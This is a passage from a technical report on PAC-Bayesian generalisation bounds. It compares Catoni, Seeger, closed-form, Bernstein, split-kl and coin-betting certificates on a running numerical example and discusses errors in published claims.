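With the running example's other numbers unchanged, this is 1.02%, compared with 1.08% from the Seeger bound. The statement covers only error-free posteriors, so a user who also wants a guarantee if errors appear has to split δ between the two bounds.

### Why a fixed c leads to a Gibbs distribution

With c fixed, the certificate depends on the posterior only through c·n·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), and it increases with that sum. So the best posterior is the one that minimises a weighted count of errors plus the divergence, and it has an explicit form:

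Q*(h) = P(h)·e^(−c·n·r(h))/Z, where Z = E[e^(−c·n·r(h))] with h drawn from P.

This is a **Gibbs distribution**, also called a Boltzmann distribution. (The Gibbs classifier is a different notion: it draws from any posterior, whether or not the posterior has this form.) To see that Q* is optimal, put its definition into the divergence of Q from Q*, which gives

c·n·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − ln Z.

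The last term does not depend on Q, and the divergence on the right is zero only when Q = Q*, so the minimiser is unique.

A classifier h makes n·r(h) errors on the sample, so each additional error multiplies its weight by e^(−c), which is 0.41 at c = 0.88. A classifier with 205 errors gets about 1.2% of the weight of one with 200 if their prior weights are equal. The posterior approaches the prior as c approaches zero, and concentrates on the classifiers with the fewest errors as c grows.

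At the optimum the whole certificate collapses to

R ≤ [1 − (δZ)^(1/n)]/(1 − e^(−c)).

For a Gibbs distribution, Catoni's bound depends on the data only through Z, an average over the prior. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, use this to study features that are available during training but not when the classifier is used, such as biopsy results for a classifier that will later see only images. They compare two Gibbs distributions, one over classifiers that may use the extra feature and one over classifiers that may not. At equal c, n and δ, the distribution with the larger Z has the lower certificate, so the comparison requires two averages over priors and no sampling from either posterior. Bokov and colleagues note that this ranks the two upper bounds, and that the true risks might be in the opposite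 order.

The Gibbs distribution also helps with an objection from the start of this report, that few people want to draw a new classifier for every prediction. Catoni has a version of the bound for a single classifier h that is drawn from Q once and kept. It replaces r(Q) with r(h) and the divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)), and the probability 1 − δ then covers both the sample and the draw. Under Q*, the sum c·n·r(h) + ln(Q*(h)/P(h)) equals −ln Z for every h, so the drawn classifier gets the same certificate as the average over Q*. This version holds for one training rule at a time, so redrawing until a good classifier appears would invalidate the guarantee.

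The Gibbs distribution can be hard to use in practice because sampling from it usually takes a Markov chain, and Germain and colleagues object that nobody knows how long the chain must run before its output is accurate. They restrict themselves to linear classifiers and to Gaussian posteriors with unit variance in every direction, centred on a weight vector w. The quantity to minimise is then c times the expected number of training errors plus half the squared distance from w to the centre of the prior. With the prior centred at zero, a soft-margin support vector machine minimises almost the same thing, but with the convex hinge loss in place of the expected number of errors. The expected number counts errors more faithfully but gives the objective several local minima, so Germain and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10 random starting points for small c and from 100 when c was above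 10.

They also found a valid use for a c chosen after seeing the data. One of their algorithms picks c by tenfold cross-validation on the training set, minimises the fixed-c objective, and then computes the certificate from the Seeger bound. Since the Seeger bound covers all posteriors at once, the certificate is valid however the posterior was chosen. The resulting classifiers were competitive with support vector machines and with AdaBoost, a popular method for combining weak classifiers. An algorithm that minimised the Seeger bound directly, with no prior knowledge and no cross-validation, generally had a much higher true risk, so the posterior with the lowest certificate need not have the lowest true risk.

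### A version for all c at once

If c only needs to vary freely, one can start from the Seeger bound and read the variational formula backwards. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes Bounds*, do this. Given kl(r‖R) ≤ ε, every φ_c(r, R) is at most ε as well, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors and all c > 0 simultaneously,

R ≤ [1 − exp(−c·r − ε)]/(1 − exp(−c)).

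This has the same form as Catoni's bound, but with ε in place of ε₀, which restores the ln(2√n) term. The user may now choose c after seeing the data. By the identity above, the best c gives kl⁻¹(r, ε), which is 4.79% in the running example, so the new form does not lower any certificate.

Catoni's bound has an advantage in training. For a given c the best posterior is the Gibbs distribution, and for a given posterior there is a best c, so a program can alternate between the two without ever increasing the bound. The posterior that minimises the Seeger bound must also be a Gibbs distribution, with a c that depends on the sample. This is hard to see from Seeger's original form, which is not an explicit function of r and the divergence. When r is strictly between 0 and 1, the best c is ln[q(1−r)/(r(1−q))], where q = kl⁻¹(r, ε) can be found with one bisection. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues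 describe the search for the best c as tedious because the bound is not convex in c, but this seems too pessimistic.

### The linear bound, and whether it is equivalent

The 2023 paper goes one step further, to a bound that is linear in r and ε. Since 1 − e^(−x) is never more than x, the previous inequality implies

R ≤ (c·r + ε)/(1 − e^(−c)) for all c > 0.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues write it with γ = 1/(1−e^(−c)), which turns it into

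R ≤ γ·ln(γ/(γ−1))·r + γ·ε for all γ > 1.

They call this a fast-rate bound, meaning that when r = 0 and the divergence stays the same, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to the logarithm. Catoni had used the same simplification for fixed c. The abstract's claim that the fast-rate bound is equivalent to Seeger's caught attention.

The running example shows that the claim is false for the linear bound as it stands. At the best γ, 1.70, the linear bound is about 1.51r + 1.70ε, or 4.86%, while the Seeger bound is 4.79%. With no errors on the sample, the linear bound falls towards ε, or 1.083%, as γ approaches 1, while the exact inverse is 1 − e^(−ε), or 1.077%. The gap is larger at an empirical risk of 0.50, where the linear bound is 61.1% and the Seeger bound is 57.3%.

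No choice of γ can close the gap in general, because the best linear bound and the upper inverse scale differently. Doubling both r and ε doubles every bound in the linear family, so it doubles the best one. In the running example, it raises the upper inverse from 4.79% to 9.44%, which is less than double (9.58%).

One can also say precisely what the linear bound inverts. Minimising it over c amounts to solving

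r ln(r/q) + q − r = ε

for the q above r. The left-hand side plays the part of the binary KL for Poisson counts, which approximate binomial counts when errors are rare. That is why the linear bound is nearly exact at an error rate of 2% and poor at 50%.

The text published in 2024 repairs the claim by changing the theorem. The fast-rate bound there has a second parameter, t, between 0 and 1 (the paper calls it c), and a constant term:

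R ≤ γ·[t·(r·ln(γ/(γ−1)) + ε) + 1 − t + t·ln t].

The inequality 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x bounds the curve 1 − e^(−x) by its tangent at x = 0. The second parameter allows a tangent at any other point. The best tangent touches the curve at the x where the bound is evaluated, so minimising over both parameters gives exactly kl⁻¹(r, ε). The purely linear bound remains as a corollary with t = 1, and the paper now calls it "a weaker version".

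In the running example the optimum is at γ = 1.68 and t = 0.972, where the bound reads

1.47r + 1.63ε + 0.0007 = 4.79%.

The two coefficients are the derivatives of the upper inverse with respect to r and ε that Reeb and colleagues derived for gradient descent. The surface kl⁻¹(r, ε) is concave, and the two-parameter bound is its tangent plane at the observed values. The two-parameter bound is therefore equivalent to the Seeger bound only in the sense that, for each sample, some linear function of r and ε with a constant term gives the Seeger certificate, and the coefficients change with the sample. The conclusion of the 2024 text still says that a linear combination of the two terms characterises the bound "completely", but without the constant term the combination is only an approximation.

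The linear bound works fairly well as a training objective. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the MNIST digits with several bounds as objectives and certified every result with the Seeger bound. Training on the linear bound led to a certificate of 17.5%, and training on the Seeger bound, with the gradients of Reeb and colleagues, led to 16.9%. The linear bound is less suitable for computing the final certificate. For the network trained on the Seeger bound, it would give about 17.9%, one percentage point more than the inverse gives for the same risk and divergence.

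## 2013 to 2025: closed-form approximations and the Hoeffding-type bound

The linear bound is one of several explicit formulas that lie above the upper inverse. Most of them come from the same argument. Suppose that a function f(r, q) never exceeds kl(r‖q) for q ≥ r, and that it increases with q over that range. If the Seeger bound holds and R is at least r, then

f(r, R) ≤ kl(r‖R) ≤ ε,

so R is at most the q that solves f(r, q) = ε. (If R is below r, the solution is still an upper limit, because it is never less than r.) With an f that ordinary algebra can solve for q, the certificate needs no search. It is looser than the exact one, because a smaller f rules out fewer candidates.

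The first inequality holds for all numbers r and q, with no probability involved, so all the formulas in this section hold on every sample where the Seeger bound does. A user can compute several and keep the lowest without dividing δ among them, but cannot do this with Catoni's bound at different values of c.

One can also bound kl⁻¹(r, ε) from above directly, without starting from an f. García-Pérez and colleagues consider this the stronger approach because it requires an explicit formula only for the certificate, not also for ε.

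### The Hoeffding-type bound

Pinsker's inequality, with f(r, q) = 2(q−r)², gives the limit that served earlier as a starting point for Newton's method:

R ≤ r + √(ε/2).

This is Hoeffding's inequality with KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). In the running example it gives 9.36%, slightly better than the 9.6% from McAllester's bound with the 2003 constants but almost twice the exact 4.79%. With the same empirical risk and divergence, the Pinsker form would need about 70,000 examples to reach 4.79%, seven times as many as the exact inverse needs. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) warns that the Pinsker step loosens the bound significantly, especially when the empirical risk is close to zero.

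### Using the error rate in place of the fair coin's variance

Pinsker's inequality in effect uses 1/4 for the variance q(1−q). When q is small, q itself is a much better upper limit on the variance. This leads to a refined inequality, for q > r:

kl(r‖q) ≥ (q−r)²/(2q).

The proof again compares how fast the two sides grow with q. The left-hand side grows at the rate (q−r)/(q(1−q)), which is at least (q−r)/q. The right-hand side grows at the rate (q−r)/q minus a positive term. Both sides are zero at q = r, so the left-hand side is larger for q > r.

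Applied to the Seeger bound, the refined inequality gives

R − r ≤ √(2Rε).

The unknown R is now on both sides, and authors have dealt with this in three ways.

Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013), in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, state the version

R ≤ r + 2ε + √(2rε),

which they credit to McAllester's 2003 paper. It gives 6.25% in the running example.

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, split the square root with the inequality √(xy) ≤ (λx + y/λ)/2, which holds for every λ > 0. Taking x = R and y = 2ε gives R − r ≤ λR/2 + ε/λ, and hence

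R ≤ r/(1 − λ/2) + ε/(λ(1 − λ/2)) for all λ between 0 and 2.

The bound holds for all λ simultaneously, so λ may depend on the data. The bound is smallest at λ = 2/(1 + √(1 + 2r/ε)). In the running example, this λ is 0.63 and the bound is 5.43%.

Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, solve the inequality exactly. It is quadratic in √R, and its larger root gives

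R ≤ (√(r + ε/2) + √(ε/2))² = r + ε + √(2rε + ε²).

This is also 5.43%. The inequality that Thiemann and colleagues use becomes an equality at the best λ, so their bound with that λ always equals the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues. Applying √(x+y) ≤ √x + √y to this shared bound gives the form of Tolstikhin and Seldin, which is 0.8 percentage points looser here.

Setting λ = 1 gives 2(r + ε), which is easy to work out in one's head. Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022) use the smaller of this and the Pinsker form in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*. In the running example, 2(r + ε) is 6.17%, lower than the 6.25% from Tolstikhin and Seldin's more complicated formula.

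Thiemann and colleagues' bound is also a relaxation of the linear bound from the previous section, (c·r + ε)/(1 − e^(−c)). Since 1 − e^(−c) is at least c − c²/2, replacing the denominator with c − c²/2 can only raise the bound, and it gives their formula with λ = c. This replacement accounts for the difference between 4.86% and 5.43%.

The same method gives lower limits on the true risk. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) derives R ≥ (1 − γ/2)·r − ε/γ for all γ > 0. The best choice of γ gives a lower limit of r − √(2rε). In the running example this limit is −0.08%, which is useless, while exact inversion gives 0.57%.

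### Two refinements and their earlier history

The tightest closed form at low error rates is

R ≤ r + ε + √(2rε).

It needs two elementary inequalities. The first is ln x ≥ 1 − 1/x, which shows that the second term of the binary KL, (1−r) ln((1−r)/(1−q)), is at least q − r. Therefore

kl(r‖q) ≥ q − r − r ln(q/r).

The right-hand side is the Poisson version of the divergence, the one that the best linear bound inverts. The second inequality is 1 + ln x ≤ √(2x−1) for x ≥ 1. Both sides equal 1 at x = 1, and the right-hand side grows at least as fast because √(2x−1) is never more than x. With x = q/r, this gives

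kl(r‖q) ≥ q − √(2qr − r²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for q produces the bound, which is 5.16% in the running example.

García-Pérez and colleagues presented this formula as new in 2025, without citing the 2024 paper by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, where it appears as the "mixed-rate bound". The 2025 paper proves the last inequality above by comparing derivatives, while the 2024 paper starts from the linear bound, replaces its logarithm with a simpler expression and then minimises over γ.

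The other refinement in the 2025 paper improves the inequality behind Rivasplata and colleagues' bound by a factor of 1 − r in the denominator:

kl(r‖q) ≥ (q−r)²/(2q(1−r)).

Its proof compares growth rates in the same way, but replaces 1 − q with 1 − r instead of with 1. The result is the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues with (1−r)ε in place of ε. At an empirical risk of 2%, this lowers the bound only slightly, from 5.43% to 5.38%.

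This inequality also follows from an older one. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives a two-term version of the refined Pinsker inequality, which it traces to work by Marton and Samson between 1996 and 2000. For q > r it reads

kl(r‖q) ≥ (q−r)²/(2q) + (q−r)²/(2(1−r)).

Adding the fractions gives the 2025 expression multiplied by 1 + q − r, so the older inequality is slightly stronger. Solving it for q requires finding the root of a cubic equation, which is presumably why nobody uses it for certificates. In the running example the solution is 5.30%.

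### The formulas compared

The table gives the certificate from each formula for three empirical risks. The sample size, divergence and δ are those of the running example, so ε is always 0.01083.

| Certificate | r = 0 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse, kl⁻¹(r, ε) | 1.08% | 4.79% | 47.3% |
| r + ε + √(2rε) | 1.08% | 5.16% | 50.4% |
| Refinement with 1 − r | 2.17% | 5.38% | 47.9% |
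| Rivasplata and colleagues, or Thiemann and colleagues with the best λ | 2.17% | 5.43% | 50.5% |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 2.17% | 6.25% | 51.5% |
| Pinsker form, r + √(ε/2) | 7.36% | 9.36% | 47.4% |

The Pinsker form is by far the worst in the first two columns and the best closed form in the last. For this reason, García-Pérez and colleagues object to surveys that describe Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound as simply better than Pinsker's. At this ε, Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound is better only for empirical risks below about 12%.

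García-Pérez and colleagues find that the lowest of these formulas is always one of three, whatever the values of r and ε. At the running example's ε, r + ε + √(2rε) is lowest up to an empirical risk of about 5%, the refinement with 1 − r from there to 27%, the Pinsker form from 27% to 66%, and the refinement with 1 − r again above 66%.

In *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) had already combined two formulas in this way, taking the minimum of the Pinsker form and the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues, which they derived independently. The two formulas cross where both equal 1/4, because 1/(2q) and 2 are equal at q = 1/4. In the running example, this happens at an empirical risk of 17.6%.

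### Fast and slow rates

The columns differ because of how the bound shrinks as the sample grows. Besides the fast rate of 1/n, described in the previous section, there is a **slow rate**, at which the excess over the empirical risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Both rates omit logarithms of n and assume a fixed divergence, although the divergence grew with the sample in Seeger's experiments.

The formula r + ε + √(2rε) is called "mixed-rate" because it contains both a fast term and a slow term. The fast term is the complexity term ε, which is roughly proportional to 1/n. The slow term is √(2rε), which is roughly proportional to 1/√n unless r is zero. The fast term is larger when r is below ε/2, which means that the number of training errors is below half the numerator of ε. In the running example this threshold is 54 errors and the classifier makes 200, so the slow term is larger.

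Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 1,000,000, with the divergence fixed at 100 nats, has the following effect on the excess, in percentage points:

| Bound | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, r = 0 | 1.08 | 0.011 | 97-fold |
| Exact, r = 0.02 | 2.79 | 0.215 | 13-fold |
| Exact, r = 0.4 | 7.32 | 0.730 | 10-fold |
| Pinsker form, any r | 7.36 | 0.744 | 10-fold |

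A hundredfold increase in data reduces the excess almost a hundredfold when there are no errors and about tenfold when errors are common. At an empirical risk of 2%, the reduction is somewhat more than tenfold because the fast term still matters at n = 10,000.

A fast rate requires r to be at most of order 1/n, as Clerico and colleagues state, which means a bounded number of errors however large the sample. Tolstikhin and Seldin write that it is enough for the risk to be small compared with 1/√n. But if r shrinks like n^(−3/4), it meets their condition, while √(2rε) shrinks like n^(−7/8), and both are slower than 1/n.

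For any fixed r strictly between 0 and 1, the exact excess approaches √(2r(1−r)ε) as n grows. The excess of the Pinsker form is always √(ε/2), so the ratio between them approaches

1/(2√(r(1−r))).

In the large-sample limit, the Pinsker form's margin above the empirical risk is 3.6 times the exact inverse's at an empirical risk of 2%, 1.02 times at 40% and the same at 50%. The Pinsker form uses the variance of a fair coin, which is almost exactly right near r = 1/2. In the running example with r = 0.5, it gives 57.36% and the exact inverse gives 57.32%. At 2%, the Pinsker form needs seven times as many examples to match the exact inverse at n = 10,000, and about 13 times as many in the limit.

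The same limit shows why the factor 1 − r matters at high error rates. The closed form with this factor has the right leading term, √(2r(1−r)ε), at every empirical risk. Dropping the factor changes the leading term to √(2rε), which is only 1% too large at r = 0.02 but 29% too large at r = 0.4. When r = 0, however, the refinement with 1 − r gives 2ε, twice what r + ε + √(2rε) gives.

### When a closed form is still useful

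Exact inversion takes about 20 bisection steps, so there is no good reason to report a closed form as the final certificate. Planning a sample size does not require a closed-form bound either, because the earlier binary KL calculation gives the size explicitly. For a 5% certificate in the running example, that calculation requires about 8,900 examples, while the closed form r + ε + √(2rε) requires about 10,800.

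Closed forms are more useful in theoretical work because they show how the bound depends on its inputs and can be used in longer derivations. Dziugaite and colleagues, for example, look for the prior that gives the lowest bound on average over samples. They use a bound of the same form as that of Thiemann and colleagues, but with the parameter fixed in advance and no ln(2√n) term. Because this bound is linear in KL(Q‖P), its average depends on the prior only through the average divergence, and the best prior is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. With the exact inverse, the divergence would be inside a nonlinear function, and the best prior would not have such a simple form.

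They can also make optimisation easier. For fixed λ, the bound of Thiemann and colleagues is convex in the posterior and minimised by a Gibbs distribution. For a fixed posterior, the best λ has the explicit formula given above. Under certain conditions, alternating these two steps reaches the global minimum. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies a similar method to a bound that contains a square root, using the fact that √x is the minimum of x/(2λ) + λ/2 over positive λ. Its final guarantee comes from substituting the trained posterior into the original inequality.

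In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues train networks on the Pinsker form and on the bounds of Rivasplata et al. and Thiemann et al. The choice of formula affects the result even if the final certificate comes from exact inversion, because each formula implies a different trade-off between errors and divergence. In the running example, removing one training error offsets up to 0.90 nats of additional divergence under the exact inverse, 0.78 under r + ε + √(2rε), and only 0.29 under the Pinsker form. Training on the Pinsker form therefore keeps the posterior closer to the prior than training on the exact inverse would. A program that can use the derivatives of the exact inverse avoids this distortion and does not need a closed form for gradient descent.

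## 2013 to 2024: what the bound gives away, and tighter bounds

Even when inverted exactly, the Seeger bound is loose for three reasons. Its proof adds a logarithm of the sample size, it treats every loss between 0 and 1 as if it could only be 0 or 1, and it measures the distance from prior to posterior by the KL divergence. In the running example, with 10,000 examples and 0-1 loss, fixing any one of these would lower the certificate by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The gains are larger for small samples and for other losses.

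### The logarithm in small samples

The term ln(2√n) hardly matters in the running example, but with 30 examples it is 2.4 nats, which can exceed the divergence itself.

No bound that comes from a convex function can be lower than the Seeger certificate without this term, kl⁻¹(r, ε₀). Since users must choose the function before seeing the sample, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* also compares certificates averaged over random samples. The lower limit holds for every sample, so it also holds for the average, whatever the convex function, prior and learning algorithm.

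Langford conjectured in 2002 that the logarithm could be dropped, which would make kl⁻¹(r, ε₀) itself a valid certificate. The 2021 paper leaves this open, but shows that it would be true if some convex function had an average certificate equal to the average floor. Since that certificate could never be below the floor, the two would have to agree on practically every sample, so the floor would be a valid certificate too. A numerical search with small neural networks as the convex functions came close to the floor and never went below it. In two harder cases the search became unstable, and one possible reason given in the paper's appendix is that no such function exists. Wu and Seldin (2022) still called the question open in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*.

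Catoni's bound with a fixed c can be far from the floor. The appendix has a case with 30 examples, δ = 0.1 and an empirical risk that is always 1/2, where the divergence is 1 nat or 100 nats with equal probability. The best single c gives an average certificate of 94.3%, while the floor averages 86.1%. The paper lists 83.6% for the Seeger bound, which must be wrong because it is below the floor. The paper's own formula for that bound gives 88.7%.

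The paper's main experiment tests how tight the bounds can get when a program tunes everything about them. Each task was to learn from 30 or 60 examples where a random smooth function on [−2, 2] is positive. The researchers used 80,000 practice tasks to train networks that turn a dataset into a prior and a posterior, and to tune Catoni's c or the convex function itself. They trained separate networks for test set bounds, then compared average certificates on 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1. They used between 0 and 80% of each dataset to choose the prior, or to train the classifier for a test set bound, and the rest to compute the bound.

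The Seeger bound was the loosest, although it was also the only PAC-Bayes bound with nothing to tune. The tuned Catoni bound, the learned convex function and the floor nearly coincided, so a better convex function had almost nothing left to gain on these tasks. With 40% of the data in the prior, the Catoni bound was lower than the Chernoff test set bound at any split. Exact binomial inversion on a test set was lower still. The paper gives figures for one dataset of 30, split into 12 and 18:

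| Method | Certificate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, exact binomial inversion | 20% | 8.7% |
| PAC-Bayes, learned convex function | 22% | 4.5% |
| Test set, Chernoff bound | 24% | 8.7% |

The test-set method gave a lower certificate than PAC-Bayes, although its classifier was worse. PAC-Bayes could train on all 30 examples, and on average its classifiers also had about half the true risk of the test-set method's classifiers at this split. With this dataset's divergence of 1.43 nats and no errors on the 18 examples, the Seeger bound would be 27.8% and the floor 18.7%, so the logarithm matters a great deal at this size.

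Even without the logarithm, the bound would not match exact binomial inversion when the posterior equals the prior. It could at best give the Chernoff limit, which is looser. A PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the exact limit in that case would need a different proof, and the paper poses this as its second open problem.

### Losses that are not coin flips

Maurer replaces each loss with a coin flip of the same mean. This keeps the bound valid, but it ignores that the original losses may vary much less than coin flips.

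Suppose a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day and is scored by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The loss is always 1/2, so the empirical and true risks are both 0.5. With the running example's ε, the Seeger bound on the true risk is 57.3%, the same as for a classifier that is wrong on half the days.

Bernstein-type inequalities, named after Sergei Bernstein, use the variance. The PAC-Bayes version by Tolstikhin and Seldin estimates it from the sample. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, derive a similar **empirical Bernstein bound**:

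R ≤ r + √(2CV)/(√n − 2C/√n) + 2C/(n − 2C),

provided that 2C is below n. Here V is the variance of the losses on the sample, averaged over Q, and C is KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) plus about ln √(πn). If V is zero, only the last term remains, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A fast rate therefore requires low variance but not low risk. The forecaster's certificate falls to 52.2%. For 0-1 loss with an empirical risk of 2%, however, the formula gives up to 6.3%, well above Seeger's 4.79%.

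The **unexpected Bernstein bound**, which Zakaria Mhammedi, Peter Grünwald and Benjamin Guedj published in 2019, uses the average squared loss S instead of the variance. For a number γ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance,

R ≤ r + S·(−ln(1−γ) − γ)/γ + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(γn).

Under 0-1 loss, S equals r, and with γ = 1 − e^(−c) this is the linear simplification of Catoni's bound. It is therefore much better than the empirical version for rare errors. In the running example, a list of five values of γ gives a certificate of 4.9%. The forecaster's loss has zero variance, but its square is always 1/4, so the certificate is 58.0%, slightly worse than Seeger's. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss would lower it to 51.0%, provided that constant was chosen before seeing the data.

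### Splitting the loss in two

Wu and Seldin keep the binary KL but apply it to two parts of the loss. For a loss between a and b, choose a point s in that range and write

loss = s + (amount above s) − (amount below s).

A high true risk requires a large part above s or a small part below it. The **split-kl bound** therefore combines an upper limit on one with a lower limit on the other:

R ≤ s + (b−s)·kl⁻¹(r₊/(b−s), ε′) − (s−a)·kl₋⁻¹(r₋/(s−a), ε′).

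Here r₊ and r₋ are the average amounts above and below s on the sample, and kl₋⁻¹ is the lower inverse, the smallest q that the inequality allows. Both limits must hold, so each gets half of δ, which makes ε′ = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ))/n. For the forecaster, with s = 1/2, r₊ and r₋ are both zero and the certificate is 50.5%.

The method suits losses with three possible values. When s is the middle value, each part takes only two values, so treating it as a coin flip does not loosen the bound. A common example is the excess loss, which is a classifier's 0-1 loss minus that of a reference classifier and so equals −1, 0 or 1.

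Suppose that the two classifiers disagree about correctness on 2% of the examples, and each is right on half of those. The average excess is then zero, which becomes 1/2 when the excess is rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. With the running example's other numbers, the Seeger bound allows an excess of up to 14.6 percentage points, while the split-kl bound allows 3.1. Adding an upper bound on the reference classifier's risk to the limit on the excess gives a limit on the risk. The bound for the reference classifier needs no divergence term if held-out data are available.

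In simulations with 100 draws from three-valued distributions, the split-kl inequality for a single variable was always competitive with the best alternative and sometimes beat every alternative. But in the PAC-Bayes experiments with linear classifiers on public datasets, the split-kl, unexpected Bernstein and Seeger bounds were about equal. Wu and Seldin suspect that their priors, trained on half of the data, had already made the divergence so small that there was little left to gain.

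### Betting against a candidate risk

The coin-betting bound of Jang and colleagues handles both coin-like and steady losses without a choice of s. To test whether a classifier h has true risk q, a gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each example, bets a fraction λ of the current total that the loss will exceed q. A loss of ℓ multiplies the money by 1 + λ(ℓ − q), and a negative λ bets on a loss below q. If q is the true risk, the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of ending with 1/δ or more is then at most δ, so a large final wealth is evidence against q.

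Let W(h, q) be the wealth from the best fixed fraction in hindsight:

ln W(h, q) = max over λ of Σᵢ ln(1 + λ(ℓᵢ − q)), for λ between −1/(1−q) and 1/q.

Nobody knows the best fraction in advance, but there is a betting strategy that always ends with at least W(h, q)/g(n), where g(n) is about √(πn). Averaging over the prior and changing measure, as in Seeger's proof, then gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

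E[ln W(h, R(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(g(n)/δ), with h drawn from Q.

The user does not have to place any bets, because the proof needs only the existence of the strategy.

For 0-1 loss, the best fraction gives ln W(h, q) = n·kl(r(h)‖q). For other losses, ln(1 + λ(ℓ − q)) is a concave function of ℓ, so it lies on or above the straight line between its values at 0 and 1. Therefore ln W(h, q) is at least n·kl(r(h)‖q), and every true risk that the betting inequality allows is also allowed by Maurer's theorem. The logarithm does not change this, because g(n) is never more than 2√n. At n = 10,000 it is 177, although Maurer's unrounded estimate is lower. The empirical Bernstein bound above follows from the same inequality, so a user can take the lower of the two without dividing δ.

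The betting bound also avoids the slack that joint convexity introduces in Seeger's proof, because it keeps the average over individual classifiers. Its certificate is the largest average of R(h) that satisfies the constraint, and finding it is a convex optimisation problem. If the posterior in the running example gave equal weight to a classifier with no errors and one with an empirical risk of 4%, the certificate would be 4.72% instead of 4.79%.

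| Bound | Loss always 1/2 | 0-1 loss, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeger | 57.3% | 4.79% |
| Unexpected Bernstein, five values of γ | 58.0% | 4.9% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 52.2% | up to 6.3% |
| Split-kl with s = 1/2 | 50.5% | 4.80% |
| Coin-betting | 50.5% | at most 4.79% |

In synthetic experiments with finitely many classifiers and between 2 and 32,768 examples, the coin-betting intervals were consistently narrower than those from McAllester's, Maurer's and Tolstikhin and Seldin's bounds. Continuous posteriors are harder to handle, because ln W has no upper limit and a simulation can badly underestimate its average. To allow for this, Jang and colleagues propose multiplying the right-hand side by e (about 2.7), which alone would raise the certificate in the running example to 7.4%. They also suggest drawing n² classifiers from the posterior, which would be a hundred million in that example.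 No formula is known for the posterior that minimizes the coin-betting bound, whereas the Gibbs distribution minimizes Catoni's.

### A divergence smaller than KL

All these bounds still charge KL(Q‖P) for the move from prior to posterior. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace it with a quantity they call the ZCP divergence, after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis. With x(h) = Q(h)/P(h) − 1, it is

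D = E[|x(h)|·√(ln(1 + c²x(h)²))], with h drawn from P,

where c is now √(2n)/δ, not the Catoni parameter. For losses between 0 and 1 and a prior fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap between true and empirical risk is at most

[√2·D + 2 + √(ln(2√n/δ))]/√n

for all posteriors at once.

Apart from logarithms, D is at most of the order of √(KL·TV) + TV, where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any one set. Since TV is at most 1, the new bound is never worse in order than a McAllester-type bound, which grows with √KL. It is better when only a little of the posterior's weight has moved.

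"Better" refers to the order of growth, not the constants. If the posterior in the running example puts all its weight on one classifier with prior weight e^(−100), TV is almost 1 and the new certificate is 33.7%, compared with 9.4% from the Pinsker form.

The paper's own examples favour the new divergence. Suppose there are two classifiers and the prior puts practically all its weight on the first. The posterior keeps 99.9% there and gives 0.1% to the second, whose prior weight is so small that the KL divergence is 1,000 nats. With 10,000 examples and an empirical risk of 2%, the Seeger bound gives 15.2% and the new bound 9.0%. KL has a real weakness in such cases, but it is easy to avoid because the Seeger bound holds for all posteriors at once. A user can apply it to the first classifier alone, with practically no divergence, and assume that the second is always wrong, which gives a bound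 of 2.7%.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also have a version for the binary KL, which would be the natural alternative to Seeger's bound at low error rates. It multiplies D by roughly the square root of a Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that gives more weight to large ratios Q(h)/P(h). The complexity then grows like KL·√TV, with extra logarithms of n. The printed theorem takes the order of the Rényi divergence between 0 and 1, which looks like a misprint because the paper later uses an order slightly above 1.

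### Checking the certificate as data arrive

The Seeger bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A team breaks this assumption if it labels examples in batches, recomputes the certificate after each batch and stops once it is below 5%. Each recomputation is another chance for the bound to fail.

Betting arguments solve the problem. Ville's inequality, from 1939, strengthens Markov's. In a fair game, the probability that a gambler who starts with one unit and cannot go into debt ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The coin-betting bound therefore holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. For 0-1 loss it implies the Seeger bound with g(n) in place of 2√n, so the running example's certificate of 4.79% remains valid even if the team has been monitoring it all along.

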